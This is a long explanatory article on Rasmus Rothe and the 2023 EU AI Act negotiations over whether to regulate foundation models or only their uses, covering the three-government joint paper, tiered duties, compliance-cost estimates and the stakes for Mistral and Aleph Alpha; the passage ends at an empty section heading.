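# Rasmus Rothe on regulating foundation models in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

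## Rothe, the AI Act and the dispute of November 2023

Rasmus Rothe (born 1989) is a computer scientist and investor in Berlin. He has argued that European law should regulate the uses of artificial intelligence rather than the large models behind them, a question that nearly derailed the EU's AI Act in late 2023. He studied at Oxford, Princeton and ETH Zurich, where he completed a doctorate in computer vision at 26. According to Rise of AI's *Dr. Rasmus Rothe*, a conference biography, he developed an age-recognition algorithm that reached more than 150 million users. Since 2016 he and Adrian Locher have run Merantix, a company that builds and invests in AI start-ups. Rothe initiated the AI Campus, a hub for Berlin's AI community, and is a founding board member of the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), the industry body through which he works with the German government on AI strategy,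 as Berlin Science Week notes. During the dispute, the association issued the public statements. Rothe's own known remarks date from mid-2023 and March 2025.

Merantix mostly backs companies that apply AI in fields such as healthcare, cars and biotech. The Org's staff directory entry, *Rasmus Rothe*, lists him on the boards of Ficus Health, Company Shield, Deltia, Briink and Cambrium. Such companies are often downstream providers, meaning that they build someone else's model into their own products. If the law regulates only how AI is used, the maker of a medical product is responsible for a model that it did not train and perhaps cannot inspect. If the law also binds the model's developer, the maker gets better documentation, but the model may cost more or reach Europe late. An investor in such companies therefore has a large stake in the answer but no obvious side to take. Some businesses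 in a similar position wanted rules for models. Stanford CRFM, the university's research centre on foundation models, counted the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, among the supporters of binding requirements.

### Duties that follow the use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. A company's duties depended on what its system was for and grew with the harm the system could do. The law firm Cooley (2025) names four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, are banned (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). High-risk systems, which are used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as medical devices or hiring, may be sold if their makers meet a long set of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry some transparency duties, and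 minimal-risk systems carry very few duties. A language model has no risk level apart from its use. The same model would bring heavy duties in a tool that screens job applicants and almost none in a spelling checker.

This worked less well for models without any particular purpose. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, distinguished ChatGPT, an OpenAI application, from GPT-4, the model that powers it. The terms changed during the negotiations. The member states used "general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems" to mean something close to applications, whereas the final Act uses "GPAI models" for what most people in 2023 called foundation models.

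EU governments had begun working on rules for general-purpose AI before the public had heard of it. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) trace the steps in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member states in 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France then proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency proposed the full set of high-risk duties for them. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

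ChatGPT and Google's Bard then drew lawmakers' attention to the foundation models they run on. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes two camps. One wanted to regulate only products on the market. The other wanted to regulate the whole chain of production, and compared a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which the end customer never buys but the retail service depends on. The comparison has some force, because one flaw in a popular model can appear in hundreds of products whose makers cannot fix it.

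### From Parliament's vote to the walk-out

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A new Article 28b set duties for every foundation model, whatever the risk of its eventual use. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that these duties fell on the models' providers, not their users. Developers would have had to enter their models in a public EU database and disclose, among other things, the computing power behind them, their capabilities and limits, the foreseeable risks, and their benchmark results.

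Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened the first trilogue, a closed negotiation to settle the text of an EU law, immediately after the vote. Further rounds followed on 18 July and on 2 and 3 October. According to a press report cited in Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), the Commission suggested orally at the October round that all foundation models should follow a set of good practices and that some should face heavier duties, such as outside audits.

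Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, turned this into three tiers. It described them to the other governments in a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023):

- **All foundation models.** Before release, developers document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming (attacks by their own testers in search of weaknesses), and run standard evaluations. After release, they give downstream providers information and let them test the model.
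- **Very capable foundation models,** whose abilities go beyond the state of the art. Their developers also arrange regular red-teaming by outside testers, set up a system to assess and reduce risks, and accept compliance checks by independent auditors.
- **GPAI systems in wide use,** with a provisional threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Their providers owe outside red-teaming and a risk system too.

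No one had a reliable way to measure how capable a model was, so the presidency proposed using training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A model above a certain threshold would count as very capable unless its developer showed otherwise, and in exceptional cases a new AI Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable. The presidency did not name a figure but wanted to base the threshold on the strongest models due in 2024 and 2025. The AI Office would enforce the rules and could, as a last resort, suspend a model.

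The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement of 24 October co-signed by the German developer Aleph Alpha, argued that the number of operations has no bearing on the risk a model poses, and that a fixed metric would need constant updating and invite evasion. It proposed instead to require documentation and internal red-teaming for every foundation model, with outside red-teaming and audits for developers who kept their models closed. Aleph Alpha, a leading European developer, thus endorsed fairly extensive legal duties less than four weeks before three governments called for self-regulation.

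After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November, and the remaining disagreement was largely over who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

Kohn and van Neerven date the breakdown of the talks to 9 November, when, in a Council working party, Germany, France and Italy spoke against any regulation of foundation models. Table.Media (2023), in *AI Act*, reported that Parliament's representatives walked out of the technical meeting together a day later, on Friday 10 November, because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left and also placed the walk-out on the Friday. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock,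 AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he recalled giving the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" at that moment.

### The joint paper

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated their alternative, a paper of about two pages titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Italy, France and Germany, 2023). They welcomed the Act as a whole and based their case on the principle that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They wrote that the risks lie in the application, so they accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems. For foundation models, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

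The mandatory part was the model card, a short public description of a model, which many developers already published. Every developer would have to write one for each foundation model, explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments listed examples of what a card could contain, including the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. The codes of conduct could follow the principles the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process. A governance body could draft guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to this body, which should publish suspected violations.

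The governments proposed no sanctions at first, but an observation period whose length they left open. If developers repeatedly broke the codes' transparency requirements during that period and failed to correct breaches that others had reported, the EU "could" create a system of sanctions after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. This condition covered only transparency, although the governments wanted the model cards to address security as well. Until such a system existed, bad publicity would have been the main pressure on a developer who ignored the code.

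The three governments also opposed two tiers for foundation models but gave no reason in the paper. The Decoder reported their concern that a code binding only the major, mostly American providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. A critical account on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, attributed the governments' stance to pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral. The German ministers gave a different explanation. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that if Europe wanted to play in the top AI league, "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" (published by Inquirer as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Franziska Brantner, state secretary for economic affairs, spoke of balancing opportunities and risks in a field whose technical and legal terms were still unsettled.

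### Parliament's answer

Table.Media judged on 21 November that rules for foundation models would no longer win a qualified majority in the Council. Four member states can be enough to block a decision there, as Genna points out, so the three countries needed perhaps one more ally to stop the law. Parliament's negotiators called off a meeting planned for 20 November, and Voss declared that they could not accept the proposal.

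Voss, whom Meyer quotes, objected to the idea of self-regulation itself. He wrote that even minimum standards for it would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". By this argument, any code of conduct with real content would largely repeat the law, and developers would gain only freedom from enforcement. The objection is hard to rebut on documentation, since Stanford CRFM compared the rival texts and found transparency at the centre of all of them, including the joint paper. The governments had a better case for waiting on the assessment and reduction of risks, because the Spanish presidency had conceded in October that knowledge of systemic risks, and of the tools against them, was still evolving.

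Parliament's other lead negotiators showed some willingness to compromise. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that Brando Benifei, one of the two members in charge of the file, had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models to later implementing acts might be a way out, though he did not want that outcome. By 27 November the negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic duties, above all a duty to supply technical information. They still wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental standards for models with systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, and the meeting ended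 without progress.

A compromise text that the Commission had presented on 19 November got the talks moving again. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", adopted the model cards from the joint paper, and kept the tiers in a weaker form, with extra monitoring for models that posed a systemic risk. Kohn and van Neerven observed that it did not mention sanctions.

The member states' ambassadors received a fuller version with the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November 2023. All developers of GPAI models would have to evaluate and document them, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the draft, a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and a significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to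 it. Developers of a model with either would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

Developers could show that they met all these duties by following a code of practice. The three governments' joint paper had proposed codes of conduct in place of statutory duties, whereas this code was one way to prove compliance with duties set by law. A developer who did not follow the code would have to satisfy the Commission by other means.

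The ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the presidency on 1 December. Table.Media reported that France still opposed tough rules that day, while Germany and Italy were somewhat more flexible. The presidency was confident of winning all three back. The trilogue opened on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models by early the next morning. After that, a dispute over police use of AI held them up.

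## Rothe's case for regulating uses and not models

About half a year before the joint paper, Rothe submitted a written statement, *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, to the Bundestag's research committee. He asked for rules that would prevent misuse of AI and ensure ethically defensible results, but he wanted lawmakers to hold back in the short term because strict rules could push AI model development out of Europe. The statement is undated but is apparently from the committee's session on ChatGPT of 26 April 2023.

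Rothe gave his reasons on 24 May, testifying by video from New York before the Bundestag's digital affairs committee. In the transcript, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the chair introduces him as head of the German AI Association, although the association's own papers list Jörg Bienert in that post. Rothe argued that generative AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that society had to judge the purpose it was used for. He had used a model to write a birthday card the weekend before, and someone else could use the same model to spread fake news before an election. He compared foundation models to the first computer operating systems, which were of little use until developers wrote applications for them. He expected the AI applications to follow within five to ten years and wanted European companies to build them.

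The birthday card example shows that the purpose matters, but the model may matter too, because one model may invent facts or reproduce prejudices far more often than another in the same use. Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, spoke right after Rothe and argued that foundation models raise problems of bias, privacy and explainability wherever people use them. She compared a foundation model to clay, which one company makes into a vase and another into an ashtray. In her analogy, the supplier must make sure the clay is not toxic, the potter is responsible for the design, and the buyer should not throw the vase at anyone's head.

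A month later Rothe repeated his view in an interview with the technology site Tech.co. Drapkin reported in *Inside Merantix, Europe’s All-Encompassing AI Ecosystem* (2023) that Rothe thought some regulation made sense and that the law should forbid certain things, such as manipulating elections or misusing personal data. He favoured rules for specific use cases. He thought many uses in high-risk areas, such as healthcare and mobility, also promise the largest benefits, and he worried that people would stop building there if lawmakers regulated too much too soon, because "uncertainty is bad for investors, for talent". The notes to ETH Zurich's *The dawn of democracy for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), a podcast released two days later, attribute to him the same basic view that what counts is how people apply AI.

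Rothe's worry about investors is mostly about rules for uses. His example of a promising company was Vara, a Merantix venture that makes software for breast cancer screening. He said a third of Germany's screening centres already used it. A law that exempted foundation models would still place its heaviest duties on medical products like this one, so the uncertainty would remain. His point therefore supports clearer and lighter rules in general, but gives little reason to exempt foundation models.

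At the Bundestag hearing, Rothe mainly asked for a faster way to regulate generative AI. The Commission, the Council and Parliament had each produced a draft with a different view of the technology, and even researchers did not know what models would be able to do in six or eighteen months. Rothe wanted to take this part of regulation out of the legislative process and hand it to the private sector or a task force of experts. Companies could certify themselves, or private bodies could approve models, much as Germany's TÜV inspection companies approve cars. For safety-critical applications, he suggested expert review modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

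These proposals differ a good deal in strictness. Self-certification lets a company judge its own work. Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, told the same hearing that the draft Act already relied on it for all high-risk systems except biometric ones. A TÜV for AI would give the decision to an outside body, and Rothe meant it to examine models. He did not say whether a developer could sell a model without its approval. He also asked for exact, almost mathematical rules, such as a metric for the fairness of an algorithm. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, said that nobody had yet settled what "bias" meant in detail, so someone would first have to choose the metric.

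After Parliament's vote in June, Rothe signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and Parliament, together with many executives and investors and a few academics. Mistral's three founders, Bienert, and the German association's managing director, Daniel Abbou, also signed it. The signatories complained that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". But they also wrote that labels for AI-generated content, safety tests before release and a duty of care in developing models "are requirements that must be enforced". They wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body.

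The letter is worded collectively, but by signing it Rothe endorsed enforced safety tests for new models. This went further than the three governments' November proposal to start without sanctions. The signatories also called it bureaucratic to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law, but an EU body can enforce a safety test only if a law gives it the power to do so, and they did not resolve this conflict.

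No remarks by Rothe are known from November or December 2023, so the association's papers are the best evidence of what a group he helped lead wanted during the dispute.

### The association's minimum duties

On 14 June, the day of Parliament's vote, the association (KI Bundesverband 2023) objected that special rules for foundation models contradicted the EU's aim of a technology-neutral law. It argued that the rules treated every such model as suspect, as if it were a high-risk application. Abbou warned of compliance costs and liability risks for European developers. The association instead proposed a general duty to label content made by generative AI. Such a label would inform the reader of a text, but it would not help a company that wants to build a product on the model and needs to know how reliable the model is.

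By autumn the association was asking for more. The German AI Association (2023) published its main statement on the dispute on 30 November, the same day Table.Media reported that Germany's data protection authorities opposed self-regulation and wanted rules for foundation models. Some of the association's members developed foundation models, while a significant proportion were small and medium-sized firms that might use them.

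It sided with Germany, France and Italy on the general principle. It wanted the Act to remain a product safety law and to focus on high-risk applications, and thus on the companies that adapt models for them. Like the three governments, it also disliked tiers. It considered training compute an impractical and inflexible measure of a model's capability, and it doubted that anyone had criteria clear and durable enough to identify models with an inherent systemic risk. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) similarly warned that thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field of research.

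On 10 December, the KI Bundesverband added in *EU AI Act* (2023) that the trend was towards smaller models that need less hardware. This is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold, since a newer, smaller model may be more capable than an older, larger one, but it is a weaker argument against having tiers at all. The association thought the number of business users was a more robust criterion, though it found the additional criteria too vague.

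The association wanted to leave copyright to existing law and cited Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightholders object to the use of their works as training data. But in May Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina, had told the Bundestag committee that no standard existed for recording such an objection, and that a developer could not search 20 million data points by hand for a veto hidden in a tag. The association accepted, however, that the AI Act might require developers to show that they complied with copyright law.

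The case against overlapping rules was stronger for medical devices, which already had their own detailed law. A later white paper, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), described how small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which overlapping laws apply to a product and how to show they comply with all of them.

The association disagreed with the three governments about developers' obligations to their customers. It supported the spirit of the Commission's compromise, which would give providers of general-purpose models obligations towards downstream providers. It asked for "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for an equally well-defined group of developers. Companies that used a model for a high-risk purpose needed enough documentation from its developer to meet their own duties and manage their liability.

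The association did not endorse pure self-regulation. It placed its proposal between the three governments' position, which it described as "mandatory self-regulation", and the rival position, Parliament's horizontal duties. It referred to obligations and a regulatory regime, and did not ask for a period without sanctions. But it did not write the list it called for or name a penalty for developers who ignored it. A government that wanted only model cards and a parliament that wanted much more could both have quoted the statement with some justification.

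The European AI Forum's October statement, which Lengoo, Nyonic and Aleph Alpha had signed, had been more specific. The Forum wanted any tiers to be based on openness. A developer who published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have only the basic duties. Developers of closed models would also have to undergo outside tests and audits, set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones, and give downstream providers information on the model, its risks and its responsible use.

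The German association was not a named signatory, so these proposals cannot be assumed to be its own. They went further than its minimum duties, because outsiders would have tested and audited closed models regardless of their use. But the lighter treatment of open models matches a concern Rothe had raised in May, that it is hard to hold developers of open-source models liable when they have no control over who uses the models and how.

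Openness is a doubtful measure of risk, however. Publishing documentation lets outsiders find faults, but publishing the model itself also lets them alter it. Commenting on the final deal in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) cited studies which found that anyone who can download a model can easily remove its safety layers. He would have banned the open release of fairly capable models and allowed access only through the developer's own servers. The forum's proposal also had a loophole, because developers could withhold business secrets and still count as open, and many would regard their training data as a business secret.

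### What a small medical company cannot find out

A company of fifteen people might make hospital software that reads a patient's records and warns the doctor about drugs the patient should not take together. The company rents the software's language model from a large developer over the internet and sees only what goes in and what comes out. A law that regulates only uses would put the heavy duties on this company.

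The company has or can get some of the necessary facts. It knows which hospitals will use the product and for which patients. It can test the software on 2,000 old records, have a pharmacist count the missed warnings, and require a doctor to confirm every result.

Suppose the software misses a dangerous combination in 2% of the records. The company needs to know why. If the training data contained little German medical text, the company should test many more rare drug names. If the model tends to overlook details in the middle of long documents, the company should split the records into shorter pieces. If the test records came from a public collection that the developer also used to train the model, the true error rate may be well above 2%. Only the developer knows what was in the training data, and its own testers may have found the weakness months ago.

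The documentation the European AI Forum proposed would answer several of these questions. It covered what data the developer had collected and how, the data for later fine-tuning, the people whose feedback had shaped the model, the model's known risks and the results of all evaluations. The forum also listed technical settings and measurements from the training run, which would help a researcher reproduce the model but would be of little use to the medical company.

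At the Bundestag hearing, Natali Helberger, professor of law and digital technology at the University of Amsterdam, gave reasons to doubt that the company could obtain such information by contract. Some large developers largely forbade customers to reverse-engineer their models. She asked whether it was fair for developers to use their terms to shift all responsibility for accurate and lawful output to downstream users, and whether they should be free to withdraw a service without notice when whole companies might depend on it. A firm of fifteen people has little power to negotiate better terms.

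The German AI Association similarly argued that without sufficient documentation, downstream companies would have to spend heavily on compliance and still face a liability risk they could not adequately manage. Many would then decide not to use the technology, so European developers would lose customers too. The remaining business might go to developers rich enough to offer an indemnity, a promise to protect customers from legal claims over the model's output. The association presented documentation duties as partly in the interest of European model developers, although it also warned against forcing them to disclose trade secrets.

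The Centre for Future Generations made a broader version of this objection in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*. It argued that exempting foundation models would burden mainly smaller businesses and everyday uses, while a handful of large technology companies regulated themselves. Spain had already proposed a remedy for part of the problem. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), providers of general-purpose systems would have had to specify possible high-risk uses and give their customers the information they needed to comply. This duty would have applied where the provider had a licence agreement with a company that used the system for such a purpose.

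Developers replied that they could not take responsibility for uses they did not control. Andrulis told the Bundestag committee that Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with its models. He compared parts of the draft to requiring computer makers to prevent people from writing nasty letters. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, made the same argument in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted. Mensch wrote that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though criminals can write malware in it, and that there is no reason to treat foundation models differently.

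This is a fair reply to a law that would make developers assess every possible use, but not to a duty to describe the model. A programmer can look up what a command in C does, but the medical company has no manual describing when the model will overlook a drug. The developer can write down the model's known weaknesses without foreseeing the hospital software. Muller said at the hearing that OpenAI had itself described many of GPT-4's risks, and that anyone who knows a model tends to invent things can conclude that it is poorly suited to diagnosis.

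### Who can fix a fault most cheaply

Documentation helps a company find a fault, but someone still has to fix it. Hacker argued in December that fixing an error a thousand times in deployment "is worse than tackling the problem at the source", meaning in the foundation model. He relied on the least-cost avoider principle, a standard idea in the economic analysis of law, which holds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the law leaves out foundation models, he wrote, the burden moves to downstream providers.

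If a thousand companies built on a model with a security weakness and each spent €5,000 protecting its product, they would spend €5 million in total. If the developer could fix the weakness for €1 million, a duty on the developer to do so would save €4 million. It would also protect the customers of companies that would never have noticed the weakness. Rothe's comparison with operating systems also supports such a duty, since a security hole in an operating system endangers every program that runs on it, and the system's maker is usually best placed to close it.

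The calculation holds only if every product has the same fault. A model's advice about doses may be reasonable for adults but dangerous when a hospital uses the software for children. The medical company knows that its product will be used on a children's ward and the developer does not, so the company can prevent this harm more cheaply. Under the least-cost principle, developers should therefore have some duties and their customers others. This is inconsistent with regulating uses alone, but most rules could still concern uses.

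Hacker had held much the same view in May. He told the Bundestag committee that all foundation models needed certain minimum standards, for instance on training data and the moderation of harmful content, but that rules for models should be the exception. He argued that risks should be managed at the level of the application, because no developer could work through a million possible uses in advance. He also wanted companies along the whole chain to have rights to information, since normally no single company had all the facts needed to comply with the Act. In the summer he signed the same open letter as Rothe.

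By December Hacker was asking for more regulation of the models themselves. He called the agreed minimum standards "extremely toothless" because they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He wanted every developer of a foundation model to provide adequate cybersecurity, carry out red-teaming and maintain a system to prevent illegal output.

With its minimum duties, the association conceded part of his argument, that a downstream company cannot meet its own obligations without the developer's help and that a voluntary promise of help may not be enough. But it justified the duties almost entirely by the need for documentation. If the developer discloses that its model confuses drugs with similar names, the medical company can add a check against a drug database, as can every other company that uses the model for prescriptions. They all save the cost of discovering the fault, but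 each still pays for its own remedy. Robert Kilian, a member of the association's board, was still focused on information after the deal. In the KI Bundesverband statement of 10 December, he promised to examine the rules on sharing it closely, because he thought industry would adopt AI widely only if the law divided the burden fairly along the chain.

Rothe's May proposal would have come closer to what Hacker wanted. A private inspection body could examine each model once for all the companies that build on it, and withhold approval until the developer had fixed any serious fault. This would check the model itself, before anyone knew what it would be used for. But it would protect the medical company only if developers had to submit their models for inspection, and Rothe left that open.

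## Would binding rules have harmed Aleph Alpha and Mistral?

Rothe had warned the Bundestag in writing that strict rules could push AI model development out of Europe. By November 2023, the debate over that risk had narrowed to two companies, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris. In *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, Leicht and Hermle (2023) described the danger to such companies as the main concern of the French and German governments.

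The argument for harm is that binding rules burden small developers more, because testing and documenting a model takes much the same work whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. Developers must also disclose how they built their models, and rivals may learn from that. If European developers fall behind or leave as a result, European businesses will depend on American models.

Cédric O, a former French digital minister who led Mistral's lobbying, told the news site Sifted that the Act could kill the company. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, he argued that rules for developing foundation models would create administrative work that European start-ups lacked the resources to handle. Arthur Mensch instead argued from principle. His comparison with the programming language C, which Willison quoted, applies regardless of the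 developer's size, so it would exempt OpenAI as much as Mistral.

The German AI Association and the European AI Forum, whose October statement Aleph Alpha had signed, raised the concern about trade secrets. The argument about dependence was strongest in France. In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis on the French and German positions, Haziyev (2025) links the French stance on foundation models to a wish to build up European champions and rely less on foreign suppliers. Haziyev found Germany more concerned with legal clarity and accountability in high-risk uses.

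### The two companies in late 2023

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in 2023. Orrick (2026), a law firm that advises the company, lists a first funding round of €105 million that June and a second of €385 million in December. Two days after the negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral openly released Mixtral 8x7B, a model that combines eight smaller expert models. Hacker wrote in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) that it rivalled or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 about a year earlier, and Mistral was still well behind GPT-4.

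Aleph Alpha was further behind. Leicht noted that the company compared its best public model, Luminous Supreme, only with the original GPT-3 from 2020. Aleph Alpha had just announced funding pledges of about €500 million from German businesses. But almost three years later, Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) put its total venture funding at about $126 million, so much of the pledged money apparently took a form other than venture funding. Its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a short report on a Chinese financial site.

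Both companies had political connections. Meyer described O as a close ally of President Macron, and the German government as an enthusiastic supporter of Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for binding rules, publicly objected to O's role, saying that former ministers should stay out of politics on subjects they used to oversee. The connections help explain why governments listened to the companies, but O could still have been right about the costs.

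### What compliance would have cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b. The Future Society, a policy organisation that wanted stricter rules than those then proposed, chose Article 28b because it was the most burdensome of the competing texts. It based the estimate on public data, expert interviews, and the cost of similar checks on cars and medical devices, and called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It counted only the work that Article 28b would add to what developers already did.

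For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated that internal evaluation would cost €362,500, assuming five extra employees worked on it for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation would cost €101,162, assuming experts charged $3,000 a day and the model had a 10% chance of failing and needing a second round. Documentation and a quality management system would add a flat €360,000. For larger models, it assumed longer evaluations and more failures. It then compared these costs with the total investment in a model, meaning chips, other hardware, energy and a year's salaries.

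| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

O was right that the burden falls unevenly. Between the smallest and the largest model, investment grows more than thirtyfold while the compliance cost less than doubles, so the smallest developer in the table pays about nineteen times as much relative to its investment. But the amount is small, since €824,000 was less than 1% of the money Mistral raised in its first round. Hacker rounded the estimate to 1% and wrote that everyone, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could and should spend that much on safety.

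That conclusion was a little hasty, because the estimate was not made for companies like Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The Future Society knew of only six companies with models above 10^24 operations, and none was European. It also assumed that every developer spent €41 million a year on salaries, half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, and bought its own chips. For a start-up that spends €10 million on staff and €5 million on renting chips, the same €824,000 would be about 5.5% of its investment. European salaries would lower the cost, but a company that releases several models a year would have to pay for each evaluation. For Aleph Alpha, evaluating a single model could have cost close to a year's revenue, a noticeable expense but one its investors could have covered.

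The larger gap in the estimate is delay. The estimate includes testers' wages but not the sales a company loses while it waits for them to finish. If three months of testing held up a release and the rest of the staff had nothing else to do, a developer with €41 million in annual salaries would pay them €10 million during the wait, twelve times the compliance cost. This is a worst case, since a developer can run some tests during training and start on the next model during the rest. But even a short delay matters, because a new model may be out of date within months.

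The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. Article 28b required "appropriate levels" of interpretability, but nobody could say how well people had to understand a model's inner workings to meet that requirement. The Future Society acknowledged that no technical standards existed yet. A large company can hire lawyers and argue with the regulator for years, whereas a start-up may have to explain the risk to investors before its next funding round. Rothe's remark that uncertainty is bad for investors therefore applies to model developers, even if their estimated compliance costs are low.

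The fear that the rules would expose trade secrets was probably exaggerated. Under Article 28b, developers would have given their detailed documentation to customers and kept it available to the authorities for ten years. The public would have seen the database entry and, for generative models, a summary of the copyrighted training data. A competitor could still have become a customer and read the documentation, so the law would have needed to limit what developers handed over, but it could have done so without dropping the duty.

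Aleph Alpha had also endorsed much of this work in the forum's October statement, as had Mistral's founders in the open letter that Rothe signed. The same work seems unlikely to have ruined either company once Parliament required it, unless the real problem was the vague wording and the penalties.

A tiered law would have spared Aleph Alpha and Mistral most of the cost of compliance. The Future Society counted only OpenAI and perhaps Inflection, another American company, above 10^25 operations. Neither European company was likely to reach the upper tiers of Spain's October proposal soon. The three governments still rejected tiers, which were the simplest way to keep compliance cheap for small developers, if that was their aim.

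### Developers or their customers

Like Rothe, Leicht and Hermle saw Europe's opportunity mainly in applications, but they drew the opposite conclusion about the law. They argued that Europe should put the duties on developers because it would have many companies that used models and few that developed them.

They doubted that an exemption could produce a European rival to OpenAI. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, twenty times what German businesses had pledged to Aleph Alpha. An entire EU subsidy programme for microelectronics totalled €8.1 billion, shared among 56 companies. A compliance cost of one million hardly matters next to a gap of several billion euros. American firms also had far more data from their own users and attracted many of Europe's best researchers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings working paper, similarly finds that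 the fixed cost of training pushes the market for the most advanced models towards a few large firms.

Some people hoped that European developers could instead specialise in safe models that comply with EU law. Leicht and Hermle replied that such companies had little reason to fear strict rules, because the rules would force their competitors to meet the same standard.

They also argued that leaving safety to customers would weaken competition between developers. A customer that has to make a model safe will build filters and tests around that model's weaknesses, and would have to redo much of this work to switch to another model. A small developer such as Mistral would then find it harder to win customers from OpenAI, even with a better or cheaper model. Rules that made every model meet the same basic standard would make switching easier, and so might help the companies that the three governments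 wanted to protect.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* cited support from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 enterprises and objected to leaving the burden with application developers. Defenders of the use-based approach could answer that customers with strict duties will demand safer models. Leicht and Hermle doubted this, because there were only a handful of top developers and customers could not easily switch between them.

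They gave no estimate of what downstream companies would save, and they assumed that developers would keep serving Europe whatever the rules. A hospital software company gains nothing from good documentation if the best model arrives in Europe six months late. They were also sceptical of tiered rules. If a company built on a small, exempt model, it would have to do the missing safety work itself, which would make the model less attractive, or the work would not get done. This is a real drawback of exempting Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and it would fall on the customers those two companies needed to win.

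### Growth, a merger and a request for a pause

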